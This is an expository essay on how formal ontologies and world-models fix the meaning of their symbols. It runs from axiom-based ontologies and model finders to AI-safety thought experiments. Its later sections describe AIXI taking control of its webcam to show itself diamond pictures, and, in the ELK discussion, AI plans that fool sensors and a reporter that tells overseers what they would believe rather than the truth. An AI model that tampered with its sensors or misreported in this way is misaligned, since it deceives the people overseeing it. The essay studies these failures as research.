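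Each axiom excludes the structures in which it is false, so more axioms leave fewer structures. Hayes also wanted the theory to be dense, with many facts for each concept, because the symbols in a sparse theory can be interpreted in too many ways. "Some containers are inside others" is true of boxes, but also of brackets in a formula. If we add that liquid runs out of a container through any hole below the liquid's surface and wets whatever is underneath, anyone who reinterprets "container" also has to reinterpret "liquid", "hole", "surface" and "below" to match.

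A permutation of the objects supplies all of these at once, so density cannot exclude every unintended reading. But density does make each outside connection more valuable. Once someone ties two of the shelf names to their shelves, the complete shelf axioms determine which shelves the other names refer to. Tying a few symbols in a dense theory to sensors might fix the meanings of many others in the same way.

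Drew McDermott had worked on similar projects but turned against them in 1987. Before a program exists, the natural way to judge axioms is to test whether the expected conclusions can be deduced from them. McDermott argued that much everyday reasoning isn't deduction. Someone who sees a wet floor guesses that a pipe is leaking, though a wet floor doesn't imply a leak. Good axioms can therefore fail the test, and researchers can't tell what to write down without thinking about how a program will use it.

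Ernest Davis, who sympathised with the project, worried instead that nobody could say what the intended theory was. People's beliefs about physics vary and may contradict one another, and much of what they know about shapes is hard to put into words. Most people can see why a small bump on a screw matters more than a small pit, but few could describe the screw's shape. Hayes told Davis about a two-hour argument over whether a picture on the wall of a room is *in* the room. Adding axioms doesn't resolve such disagreements, because the designers themselves have not decided which interpretation they intend.

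Davis preferred to start with a "microworld", a small range of physical behaviour, and to define a mathematical structure for it before writing axioms. In one example, solid objects move through space and a blade destroys whatever material it passes through. If this leaves an object in two pieces, the object ceases to exist and two new ones replace it, even if one piece is only a shaving. This rule is definite, and a designer can check axioms against it, although people don't normally talk about shavings this way.

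### Guarino's intended structures

By the 1990s engineers wanted ontologies that several computer systems could share. In 1998 Nicola Guarino defined an ontology as a set of axioms designed so that the structures satisfying them approximate the intended structures as well as possible, and this became a standard definition. It depends on what an intended structure is, and Guarino and Giaretta (1995) had already argued in *Ontologies and Knowledge Bases* that a single structure of the ordinary kind is not enough.

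Guarino and Giaretta's example has five blocks in two piles. A well-known textbook had represented the predicate *table*, "rests on the table", by the set of blocks it was true of, {c, e}. If someone moves c onto d, that set changes, but the meaning of *table* does not. Guarino and Giaretta therefore represent the meaning by a function from possible worlds to sets, which gives the blocks resting on the table in each possible arrangement. They define a conceptualization as a triple ⟨W, D, R⟩, where W is a set of possible worlds, D is the domain and R is a set of such functions.

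To constrain these functions, a designer needs a symbol for necessity. □φ means that φ is true in every world in W. One of their axioms is □∀x ¬on(x, x), so no block is on itself in any arrangement. Others concern fruit:

- □∀x(apple(x) → □apple(x)). Whatever is an apple is an apple in every possible world.
- ¬□∀x(red(x) → □red(x)). Something red could have been another colour.

Suppose the only apple in the domain is also the only red thing. *Apple* and *red* are then true of exactly the same objects, and no first-order sentence about the actual world can distinguish them. The two modal axioms can, because swapping the words' meanings makes the axioms false.

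The same device helps in the warehouse. If the goods happen to get heavier from left to right, "is to the left of" and "holds less than" are the same set of pairs. Write *lighter(x, y)* for "x holds less than y". The designer can add that a shelf could be to the left of a lighter one:

◇∃x∃y(left_of(x, y) ∧ lighter(y, x)),

where ◇ means "in some possible world". If *lighter* keeps its meaning, *left_of* can no longer mean "holds less than". But the axiom is still true if the two predicates trade meanings, since a shelf could also hold less than one to its left.

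The axioms also still allow a reading that reverses the row of shelves. If we swap the shelves in the same way in every possible world, every modal sentence keeps its truth value. Putnam's example of cherries and cats made the same point about whole sentences. Guarino and Giaretta accept that axioms of this sort cannot single out one conceptualization. The axioms do exclude readings that match the intended one only by coincidence, which is useful because a robot is likely to encounter a warehouse where the coincidence no longer holds.

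### Too weak and too strong

Aameri and Grüninger (2015), in *A New Look at Ontology Correctness*, turn "as well as possible" into an exact standard. The designer specifies a class of required structures. A structure is spurious if it satisfies the axioms but is not isomorphic to any required structure. An ontology with spurious structures is too weak, and one whose axioms are false in some required structure is too strong. It can be both at once. A correct ontology is neither, so

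M satisfies the axioms if and only if M is a required structure.

Designers often describe the required structures in borrowed mathematical vocabulary, such as graphs or orderings, so the ontology's structures have to be translated before anyone can compare the two sets. Aameri and Grüninger distinguish three standards, each stricter than the one before. The first requires every structure of the ontology to correspond to a required one. The second also requires every required structure to have a counterpart in the ontology, and the third adds that the correspondence must be one to one.

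A designer who wants each object to have exactly one position might reuse a theory of points and lines, with points standing for objects, lines for positions, and "lies on" for "has". But in that theory a point can lie on two lines, which would give an object two positions. Adding the axiom that every point lies on exactly one line removes these spurious structures and makes the correspondence one to one.

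The opposite mistake is to borrow too much. If a designer only needs times to be ordered, using the real numbers introduces no spurious structures, but it excludes time that advances in separate steps. A stronger theory is therefore not always safe. Aameri and Grüninger point out that in scheduling, a structure satisfying the axioms is a schedule, so a theory that omits required structures omits usable schedules.

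Two limits follow from the earlier proofs. No first-order ontology is correct if the only required structure is the ordinary natural numbers. The reversed row of shelves does not count as spurious, because the standard compares structures only up to isomorphism.

### Finding spurious structures

Programs called model finders can produce structures that satisfy a set of axioms, which logicians call models, for a designer to inspect. *The New TPTP Format for Interpretations* (Sutcliffe, Steen and Fontaine, 2024) describes the usual method for finding finite models. The program tries a domain with one object, then two, then three, and so on. At each size, it translates the axioms into a simpler logic in which another program can decide whether a model of that size exists. If the finder prints the model in full, a separate tool can check it, so the designer doesn't have to trust the finder.

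Suppose we want to describe crates stacked on a warehouse floor. The vocabulary has the name *floor* and the predicate *on(x, y)*, for "x rests directly on y". Everything except the floor is a crate. We begin with one axiom, that every crate rests on something, and check which arrangements it allows.

| Objects | Structure we reject | Axiom we add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The floor rests on itself. | The floor rests on nothing. |
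| 2 | A crate rests on itself. | Nothing rests on itself. |
| 3 | Two crates rest on each other in mid-air. | *above* is transitive, nothing is above itself, and x is above y whenever x rests on y. |
| 3 | Two crates stand side by side on the floor, but one is "above" the other. | If x is above y, then x rests on y or on something that is above y. |

With two objects, the first axiom allows 12 relations for *on*. The second leaves 3 and the third leaves 1, in which the crate rests on the floor. With three objects, the three axioms allow 9 relations, 4 of which have the crates resting on each other. If we had only prohibited such pairs, the finder would have produced a ring of three crates, and then a ring of four. The new predicate *above* excludes rings of every length.

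Five relations are left, or three if we ignore which crate is which. The crates stand side by side, or one is on top of the other, or one rests on both the floor and the other crate. The last might be a crate leaning against its neighbour. If we want to exclude it, the obvious axiom is that a crate rests on only one thing, but this would also exclude a long crate laid across two short ones. If the warehouse stacks crates that way, the axiom makes the ontology too strong. A model finder won't expose this problem, because it produces only structures that the axioms allow. We have to think of the long crate ourselves, describe it, and check that the axioms are true of it.

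A finite search also misses a stack with no bottom, in which every crate rests on another. This stack satisfies all the axioms in the table. As with the robot's routes, first-order axioms cannot exclude it unless they limit the number of crates.

The finder's output is also less informative than the table suggests. It gives something like "floor = 1; on = {(2, 1), (3, 2)}". We read this as a stack of two crates because we have crates in mind. The same output describes two lamps equally well, one hanging from the ceiling and the other from the first lamp.

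### What automated tests found

Some ontologies have thousands of axioms, too many to check by inspection. *Automatic White-Box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies* (Álvez, Hermo and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that generates tests from the form of each axiom. Most of the useful ones are "falsity-tests", sentences that should *not* follow from the ontology. If a theorem prover derives one, part of the axiom that produced the test is redundant, and the proof often helps locate a mistake.

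For example, one ontology had the axioms that any two members of a brood are siblings and that nobody is their own sibling. The first axiom didn't require the two members to be different, so any chick in a brood had to be its own sibling. The ontology therefore implied that no brood has any members. This made it far too strong, though not contradictory, since every axiom is true in a structure whose broods are all empty. Álvez and colleagues repaired the first axiom by adding the condition that the two members are different.

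They tested two first-order versions of DOLCE, an ontology of very general categories such as objects, events and qualities. They also tested FPK, axioms from the computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, and Adimen-SUMO, a first-order version of the large general ontology SUMO.

| Ontology | Axioms tested | Axioms classed as defective |
|---|---|---|
| KIF-DOLCE | 215 | 213 |
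| CASL-DOLCE | 378 | 30 |
| FPK | 5,753 | 610 |
| Adimen-SUMO 2.4 | 1,622 | 1,622 |
| Adimen-SUMO 2.6 (repaired) | 1,629 | 0 |

The defects in CASL-DOLCE and FPK were harmless redundancies. KIF-DOLCE had much more serious defects, although a theorem prover had shown it to be consistent. Its axioms implied that there are no worlds, in the ontology's own sense of "world", and adding any particular thing produced a contradiction. A consistency proof shows only that some structure satisfies the axioms, and here the structures that did so contained nothing the ontology was meant to describe.

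The prover derived 7,991 of 7,996 falsity-tests from Adimen-SUMO 2.4, using only 96 of the ontology's 7,420 axioms. A contradiction would have this effect, because anything can be derived from a contradiction, so a few bad axioms probably caused nearly all of these results. The repairs took nine rounds and covered 21 typing errors, 17 incorrect axioms, 3 redundant axioms and 47 redundant parts of axioms. Earlier tests, based on questions that the ontology should be able to answer, had found no defects.

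After the repairs, the prover derived none of the 8,010 new falsity-tests and derived the negations of 6,698. This is good evidence against one kind of error, but it gives no reason to think that *sibling* means "sibling", since an ontology that used the word for "cousin" throughout would get the same results.

### Why web ontologies say less

Most ontologies in practical use are written in languages less expressive than first-order logic. The best known of these languages is OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which the World Wide Web Consortium standardised in 2004. Its main version is based on description logics, which are mostly fragments of first-order logic chosen so that a program can always decide whether a statement follows from the ontology.

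No program can always determine whether a sentence in full first-order logic follows from a given set of axioms, and a prover may run forever when the sentence does not follow. This is a serious problem for a hospital that wants its software to sort hundreds of thousands of medical terms overnight.

OWL restricts how sentences can link objects so that a program can decide every question. A designer can write that every crate is stored in some aisle, or that a forklift carries only crates. But OWL cannot define "crate stored in the same aisle as the forklift assigned to it". That definition requires two paths to end at the same aisle, one directly from the crate and the other through its forklift. Unrestricted conditions of this kind would let a designer encode arbitrary computations, and then no program could decide every question.

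A less expressive language admits more spurious structures, because an axiom it cannot express cannot exclude any. Designers put the missing conditions in comments or in ordinary program code. This tradeoff is often worthwhile in applications such as sorting terms, where a wrong inference is a nuisance but an endless computation is worse.

Sharing an ontology between systems is riskier. Two hospitals that connect their databases through a common ontology may assume that it guarantees a common meaning. Loebe (2015), in *Ontological Semantics*, finds the usual justification for this circular. The ontology is supposed to connect formal representations by what they mean, but the usual test of whether two expressions mean the same thing is only formal equivalence. Loebe proposes giving each use of a formal language a second semantics, in which symbols refer directly to things of any kind rather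 than to items in a set-theoretic structure. This makes the intended interpretation explicit for human readers, but a reasoning program still receives only the axioms.

### Specifications for AI systems

The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues uses hand-written specifications much more ambitiously. It combines a world-model and a safety specification with a verifier, which produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure, that others can check.

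"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. At level 3, people write formulas by hand for limited properties, as engineers already do to keep drones from colliding. At level 4, the formula is still written in logic, but some of its predicates are neural networks trained to recognize concepts that nobody could define. The formula may then be right even though a network has learned the wrong concept. Researchers have since studied this failure in controlled experiments. At level 5, an AI system writes the specification in parts and people audit each part.

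Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss what happens if the world-model is wrong. Suppose the chance of an error is at most ε at each of n steps, and the verifier has proved that the system meets the specification in the world-model. Then the system meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent. This is a sensible way to allow for inaccurate predictions, but it does not cover reversed shelf names, because they make no prediction wrong.

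One of their suggestions does address meaning. A world-model could come with a relation that links each physical state to the abstract states describing it, and a proof that the abstract dynamics allow for everything that physics allows. That relation would be an explicit interpretation that specifies which arrangements of matter count as "solvent on shelf c". Producing one for a real warehouse is far beyond current methods. For many safety questions, it would also need data from outside physics, such as facts about human cells to determine whether a molecule is poisonous.

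Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the programme's revised thesis, explains two changes of plan. Because AI had progressed faster than expected, the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning its own machine-learning systems to tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. The programme also now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, because an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely to be reached in time.

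It makes sense to start with software. Ammann mentions an American military research programme in which verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood long attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter. The symbols in a software specification refer mostly to memory, files and messages, and the compiler and hardware connect them to those things, but no compiler connects a term like "solvent" to what it refers to.

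Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then understand and audit. The programme therefore funds tools that search for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These tools extend what a designer does with a model finder, and should be good at exposing specifications that are too weak. Tools for "elicitation" help people work out what they want before anyone formalises it, which addresses Davis's worry that the intended theory may not exist yet.

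The programme also calls for monitors that compare incoming observations with the world-model while a system is running. A monitor could detect that someone had moved a shelf. But if it receives its observations through the same software that attached the names in reverse, it will find no mismatch. Someone has to check the names another way, for example by walking to the shelf and reading its label.

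### Checked proofs and the statements they prove

Mathematics is now the clearest case in which people have to trust a theorem's statement rather than its proof. Lean's kernel checks the proof, but not whether the theorem written in Lean is the one people intended.

Small conventions can change what a formal statement means. Lean gives every division a value and sets 1/0 to 0. The statement "some number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics, but it has a one-line proof in Lean, with x = 0, so an AI prover that receives it can return a valid proof.

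In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, proved the Lean version of problem 124 in an online collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem asks whether every large enough number is a sum of distinct powers of certain given numbers. The Lean version followed the collection's wording, which allowed the zeroth power, 1, in the sums. An earlier published form of the question does not allow it and is considerably harder. The proof was correct but did not answer that harder question.

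This was the main thing to check when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with the company's AI system Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. People did not have to read them all to know what it proved. They needed only the final statement and the definitions it uses, which were already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that developed this part of the library. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's statement is:

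For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The condition s ≠ 1 is there because of a convention like the one for division. The zeta function ζ has no value at 1, but its definition in Lean must assign it one.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct, in a declaration quoted by Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They checked the two separately. A file can give a familiar name to an easier claim, so the checkers ran two independent comparison tools. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), these confirmed that the theorem was identical to Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis. The proof used only Lean's three standard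 axioms, so the conclusion had not been added as an assumption. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also used the result to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, a derivation that would probably have failed if the formal statement were too weak.

Mathlib's definition of ζ itself must still be checked, and mathematicians can do more than inspect it. Wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and the function is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. Only one function has both properties, up to its value at 1, and Mathlib contains proofs that its ζ has them. As with internal categoricity, this uniqueness is proved inside the theory. That is enough for mathematics, because mathematicians don't need to connect ζ to a physical object.

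The kernel can also fail. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows a tiny bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a bug, since fixed. Running several independently written checkers, as the communities did for the Riemann hypothesis, is a good defence against such bugs, but it does not help with a badly chosen statement, because all the checkers receive the same one.

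Few specifications outside mathematics have had this much scrutiny, and AI systems have begun to write them too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents study a program, write specifications for it and prove them in Lean, with almost no human involvement. On three existing codebases, the agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. An engineer can easily confirm a bug by looking at the code. A specification that is too weak is harder to notice, because the proof still succeeds and gives the engineer no reason to look.

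## Thought experiments about learned world-models

A designer who wants a goal or safety rule to refer to diamonds has to find out which variables in a learned world-model, if any, represent diamonds. Researchers have explored this problem through thought experiments, several of which give the designer unlimited computing power to rule out a lack of it as the cause of the failures.

### A simulator used as a computer

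Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program consistent with the observations so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. These programs can represent the world in any way, so someone inspecting one would struggle to identify what in it represents diamonds. *The optimizer won’t just guess your intended semantics*, an online essay, considers a natural remedy in which the designer writes the laws by which the world changes by hand, in a form people understand, and leaves only the remaining parts to the search.

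In the essay's main example, the hand-written part is a program that simulates quantum chemistry, the behaviour of atoms and molecules. Call one step of it F. The search has to find two things:

- an initial state s₀, which specifies the atoms and their arrangement
- a read-out rule g, the same at every time step, which turns a state into an observation such as a camera frame

The predicted observation at time t is g(Fᵗ(s₀)), where Fᵗ means t steps of the simulator. The simulator receives no observations while it runs, so s₀ has to contain everything the predictions depend on. The designer knows how F encodes carbon atoms, so once the search finds an s₀ and a g that reproduce all past observations, the designer should be able to identify the diamonds in any later state.

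The flaw is that a quantum-chemistry simulator can also simulate a computer, since computers are made of atoms, so s₀ can describe a computer with a program already in its memory. F then simulates the computer running, and g extracts the predictions from its output. That program can represent the planet with far fewer computational resources than F needs, because it can model most of the planet roughly and only some parts in detail. A designer who searches this state for carbon atoms will find the ones in the simulated computer. A diamond on the real table appears only as a pattern in that computer's memory, in a format nobody chose.

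The argument is strongest where the simulator is wrong. Quantum-chemistry software leaves out gravity, so if the camera filmed a falling pencil, simulating the pencil's atoms would not reproduce the film. A simulated computer could apply the law of gravity and predict the film correctly. If F were exact, the computer's main advantage would be speed, which matters only if the search penalises slow hypotheses. The essay also predicts that forbidding simulated computers would not be enough, because only a small share of the possible states and read-out rules use the simulator as intended. That small share is weaker evidence on its own, because a few simple hypotheses can outweigh many complicated ones.

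Convolutional neural networks, which process images, are the essay's example of an imposed structure that works. Each layer applies the same weights w at every position in the picture. In one dimension, the output at position i is

yᵢ = Σₖ wₖ xᵢ₊ₖ.

If the picture x shifts five pixels to the right, the output y does too, whatever the weights are (apart from effects at the edges). A network that then takes the largest output gives the same answer for the original and shifted pictures. Training cannot repurpose this structure, because the symmetry holds for every choice of weights. The essay suggests that designers may need restrictions this strong. But this restriction does not determine what a particular set of weights detects, and it is hard to think of a comparable one that would force a variable to stand for strawberries.

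Weaker measures have a mixed record. "Long Short-Term Memory", the 1997 paper that introduced LSTM networks, warned that training could "abuse" their memory cells, for example by using them as constant offsets instead of to store information over time. More recently, Anthropic's researchers tried a new activation function to make each neuron correspond to one concept. This failed, and they turned to training a separate network to pick out the concepts.

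A commenter on the essay argues that designers need not limit what a world-model can express. If the concept of a strawberry is to remain usable after the learner discovers quantum field theory, it must be present in many different hypotheses that fit the observations. The designer can therefore look for information that all the good hypotheses share. The commenter admits that this does not solve the whole problem. Researchers studying "natural latents" are trying to state when such shared information exists. One difficulty is that good hypotheses also make the same predictions about what the camera will show, so the shared information includes the strawberry's image as well as the strawberry, and the designer has to tell them apart.

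### De Blanc's maps between ontologies

A designer could instead start the system with a readable ontology and assign values to its states by hand. But the system may later replace that ontology with a better one, in which the old states no longer appear. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. One of his examples is an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. That goal depends on the movement of atoms, but a quantum ontology may contain no reference to atoms.

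Let O₀ be the old ontology, O₁ the new one, and U the function that gives each state of O₀ a utility. De Blanc's method is to find a map φ from O₁ to O₀ and use U∘φ, which means translating a new state into old terms and then looking up its utility. The map can be uncertain. If φ(t|s) is the probability it assigns to old state t when the new state is s, then the new utility of s is

U′(s) = Σₜ φ(t|s) U(t).

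De Blanc applies the method to simple world-models with finitely many hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Both ontologies have the same actions and sensor readings. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two ontologies, not on how their states are labeled. If the ontologies are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one.

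To find such a map, the method also uses a second map ψ from old states to new ones, and chooses both so that each world-model can simulate the other. Starting from a new state, we can translate it into the old ontology with φ, predict the result of an action there, and translate back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new ontology predicts directly. In matrix form, there are four conditions:

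- ψT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ for every action x.
- φT₁ˣψ should be close to T₀ˣ for every action x.
- A₀φ should be close to A₁.
- A₁ψ should be close to A₀.

The method measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the approximation q equals the true distribution p and grows as q gives less probability to what actually happens. It adds up the divergences for all the columns of these matrices and looks for the φ and ψ with the smallest total.

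In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for cell 4 and 0 for the others. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A program searched for the best maps from random starting points, and the best result of ten runs gave this φ:

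| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only new cell 5 translates into old cell 4, so the new utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

The method cannot determine whether the middle cell corresponds to old cell 2 or old cell 3. Reversing both corridors and exchanging left with right in the actions and sensor readings leaves the total divergence unchanged, so any map that favoured old cell 2 for the middle cell would have an equally good mirror image that favoured old cell 3. The program splits the middle cell almost evenly between the two. This does no harm for the original goal. But suppose the goal had been to stand anywhere in the right half of the corridor,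 with utilities 0, 0, 1 and 1. The new utilities would be 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 1. The old goal does not specify whether the middle cell belongs to the right half, and the method gives that cell roughly the average of the two possible utilities.

The translation also makes poor predictions there. Moving right from the middle cell always takes the agent to new cell 4. In the translation, φ maps the middle cell to old cell 2 with probability 0.503 and otherwise to old cell 3. Moving right shifts these to old cells 3 and 4. The best ψ then sends old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and old cell 4 to new cell 5, so new cell 4 gets a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36.

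Some symmetries leave an entire goal undetermined. In one example, an agent can turn over a coin in a closed box or leave it alone, but can never see it. The old ontology has the states "heads" and "tails", and the new one is an exact copy with the states 1 and 2. Translating 1 as heads and 2 as tails satisfies all four conditions perfectly, and so does the opposite translation. If the goal is heads, the first translation makes the agent prefer state 1 and the second makes it prefer state 2. No method that ignores the labels of states can choose between the translations. As with the reversed shelves, something outside the structure has to distinguish them. In the corridor, the sensors distinguish the two ends, so φ cannot reverse the whole row.

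De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of his paper, contains two further objections. One commenter thinks specific algorithms are at least premature while so many philosophical questions about ontologies remain open. Another asks why de Blanc chose the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if the two distributions are swapped. De Blanc fixes their order by treating each world-model's own matrices as the truth and the translated ones as approximations, but this does not explain why the measure should preserve what a designer values.

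A better alternative may be to use the evidence that led to the new ontology. When physicists found that neon has atoms of different masses, they knew that all of these atoms counted as neon in the old sense, because the atoms had come from samples of neon. The discovery supplied much of φ. This approach works if the agent has kept track of which things its old terms applied to, but it doesn't determine whether the old goal should treat the newly distinguished kinds alike.

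### The diamond maximiser

Arbital describes an agent whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The example avoids having to define complicated human values, because the amount of diamond is just the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Nobody knows how to write the program for this agent, even assuming it has unlimited computing power.

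AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers all computable hypotheses about how its actions affect its sensor readings and rewards. Its designers know what each hypothesis's outputs mean, because they are predictions about sensor data, such as the bits arriving from a webcam. But they have no general way to work out from a hypothesis's inner workings how many diamonds it implies there are. Giving AIXI the goal of seeing diamonds through its webcam would not solve this, because it could take control of the webcam and show itself pictures of diamonds.

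The next thought experiment restricts the hypotheses to ones whose contents people can read. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics. They build a version called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical atoms. Its hypotheses represent a carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. A short program can then measure the amount of diamond in any imagined future by counting the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four type-6 objects. The programmers also supply the rule that connects simulated atoms to webcam data.

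The real universe is not made of classical atoms, so experiments soon produce results that don't fit any straightforward atomic universe. AIXI-atomic cannot switch to quantum mechanics, because none of its hypotheses are quantum-mechanical. The simplest atomic universe that fits the data contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. As in the quantum-chemistry failure, the agent now tries to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe that contains the computer, and it isn't clear what the agent would do to our own universe.

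Arbital points out that the agent behaves as if it cared only about diamond made of fundamental carbon atoms. We can see why by writing out its choice. It picks the action a with the highest value of

Σₕ P(h) U(h, a),

where h ranges over hypotheses and U(h, a) is the amount of diamond it expects from a if h is true. Suppose we gave the agent quantum hypotheses as well, but its utility function returned the same constant for all of them. They would add the same amount to the score of every action, so they would never affect the choice. The agent would act exactly as if it had given them a probability of zero.

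A sensible agent would conclude that "carbon atom" had meant a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and would carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports no known candidate formula for it. Rebinding is difficult partly because it can require decisions about value. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, but forms the same chemical bonds. Before the discovery of neutrons, the goal did not need to specify whether carbon-14 counted. Arbital compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities of people.

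A real system would probably encounter the problem before it discovered any new physics. An agent with limited computing power would represent an aeroplane by its wings when doing aerodynamics, and by its atoms only when doing chemistry. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learned anything new about what they are made of.

Arbital suggests writing hypotheses in a language that represents causes explicitly, so that a program can look for the cause of a picture of a diamond. It also suggests describing the structure of diamond well enough for a program to find it again after each change of ontology. Either approach could fail if the simplest hypothesis in the new language is a simulation of some other program. The agent could also ask its programmers when it is unsure, but then it has to find them, and it won't if it defines programmers as made of fundamental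 carbon atoms.

A commenter on the page replies that the whole problem comes from an unpromising design, and that nobody would specify a serious goal by pointing at parts of a fixed ontology. They argue that an agent that learned what "programmer" means from its perceptions could use the same method again under a new physical theory, or its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its beliefs about physics. The commenter agrees that getting an agent to care about things in the world is a real problem, but thinks this is a strange way to describe it.

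This is the best reply to the diamond argument, since people learned the word "diamond" without knowing about protons and kept using it after they found out. But success then depends on the learning method, because the agent has to learn from examples that teach it about diamonds rather than pictures of them.

### Translating the state or predicting the answer

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, use a thought experiment to examine what such examples can teach. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. People can watch the diamond through a camera but don't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system does it for them. The system contains a predictor, which takes the video so far and a possible series of actions and predicts what the camera will show.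 The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

Some of those actions might leave the camera showing a perfect picture even though the diamond is gone. To predict the picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some way. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training another component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

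Let z be the predictor's internal state and v(z) the part of it that corresponds to the actions and the whole video, including the predicted part. Let B(v) be the beliefs about the world that a human would form after seeing v, and let Answer(q, b) be the answer to question q according to beliefs b. Training might produce two quite different reporters.

*Direct translation* uses a map c from the predictor's variables to the human's:

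R₁(q, z) = Answer(q, c(z)).

For example, the human may think of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor has a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The map c locates the diamond from these variables and returns the human's description that fits.

*Human simulation* takes only the actions and video from the predictor's state, and predicts what a person would conclude from them:

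R₂(q, z) = Answer(q, B(v(z))).

The first formula yields what the human should believe, given what the predictor represents. The second yields what the human would believe after watching.

For training, people need questions they can answer with confidence. They can have a weak AI system operate the vault, so that anything that goes wrong is obvious on the video. In all these cases the human's beliefs are right, so B(v(z)) and c(z) give the same answers and both reporters match every label.

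| What happens to the diamond | Human label | Direct translation | Human simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief visibly swaps it for a lump of glass | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it while the camera plays an old recording | (not in the training data) | No | Yes |

Only the last case separates the two, and nobody can label it correctly from the video. Leaving it out is also better, because a person would label it "yes", and training would then favour human simulation, which reproduces that mistake.

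A guard who walked into the vault could find out at once which of the two reporters was right, whereas no sentence distinguishes the reversed shelves from the intended ones. An obvious reply is to add more checks of this kind, along with more cameras. Christiano and colleagues agree that extra sensors are worth having, but they expect that a capable enough system could find plans that fool all of them. They don't want safety to depend on installing sensors faster than the system can defeat them.

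They also admit that training could plausibly produce direct translation, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on and putting this into words may be the most natural way to answer. They argue only that the labels don't guarantee it. To make the argument definite, they assume that both the predictor and the human use Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. Real systems are messier, but the assumption is acceptable in a counterexample because a training method that is supposed to work in all cases has to work in this one. The counterexample doesn't show how often training would produce human simulation in practice.

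### Attempts to favour direct translation

If the labels fit both reporters, training needs some other way to favour direct translation. Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* sorts most of them into families and gives a counterexample to each family. The Center awarded 32 prizes, and the total including honourable mentions was $274,000.

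One family of proposals requires the reporter's answers to change gradually. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows a film of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt and half as long in each attempt after that. By the tenth attempt it takes about two milliseconds and fits between two frames of the video. Under human simulation, the reporter answers that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts and safe in the tenth. Under direct translation, its answers about the ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same, because almost the same thing happened. A penalty for sudden changes should therefore favour direct translation.

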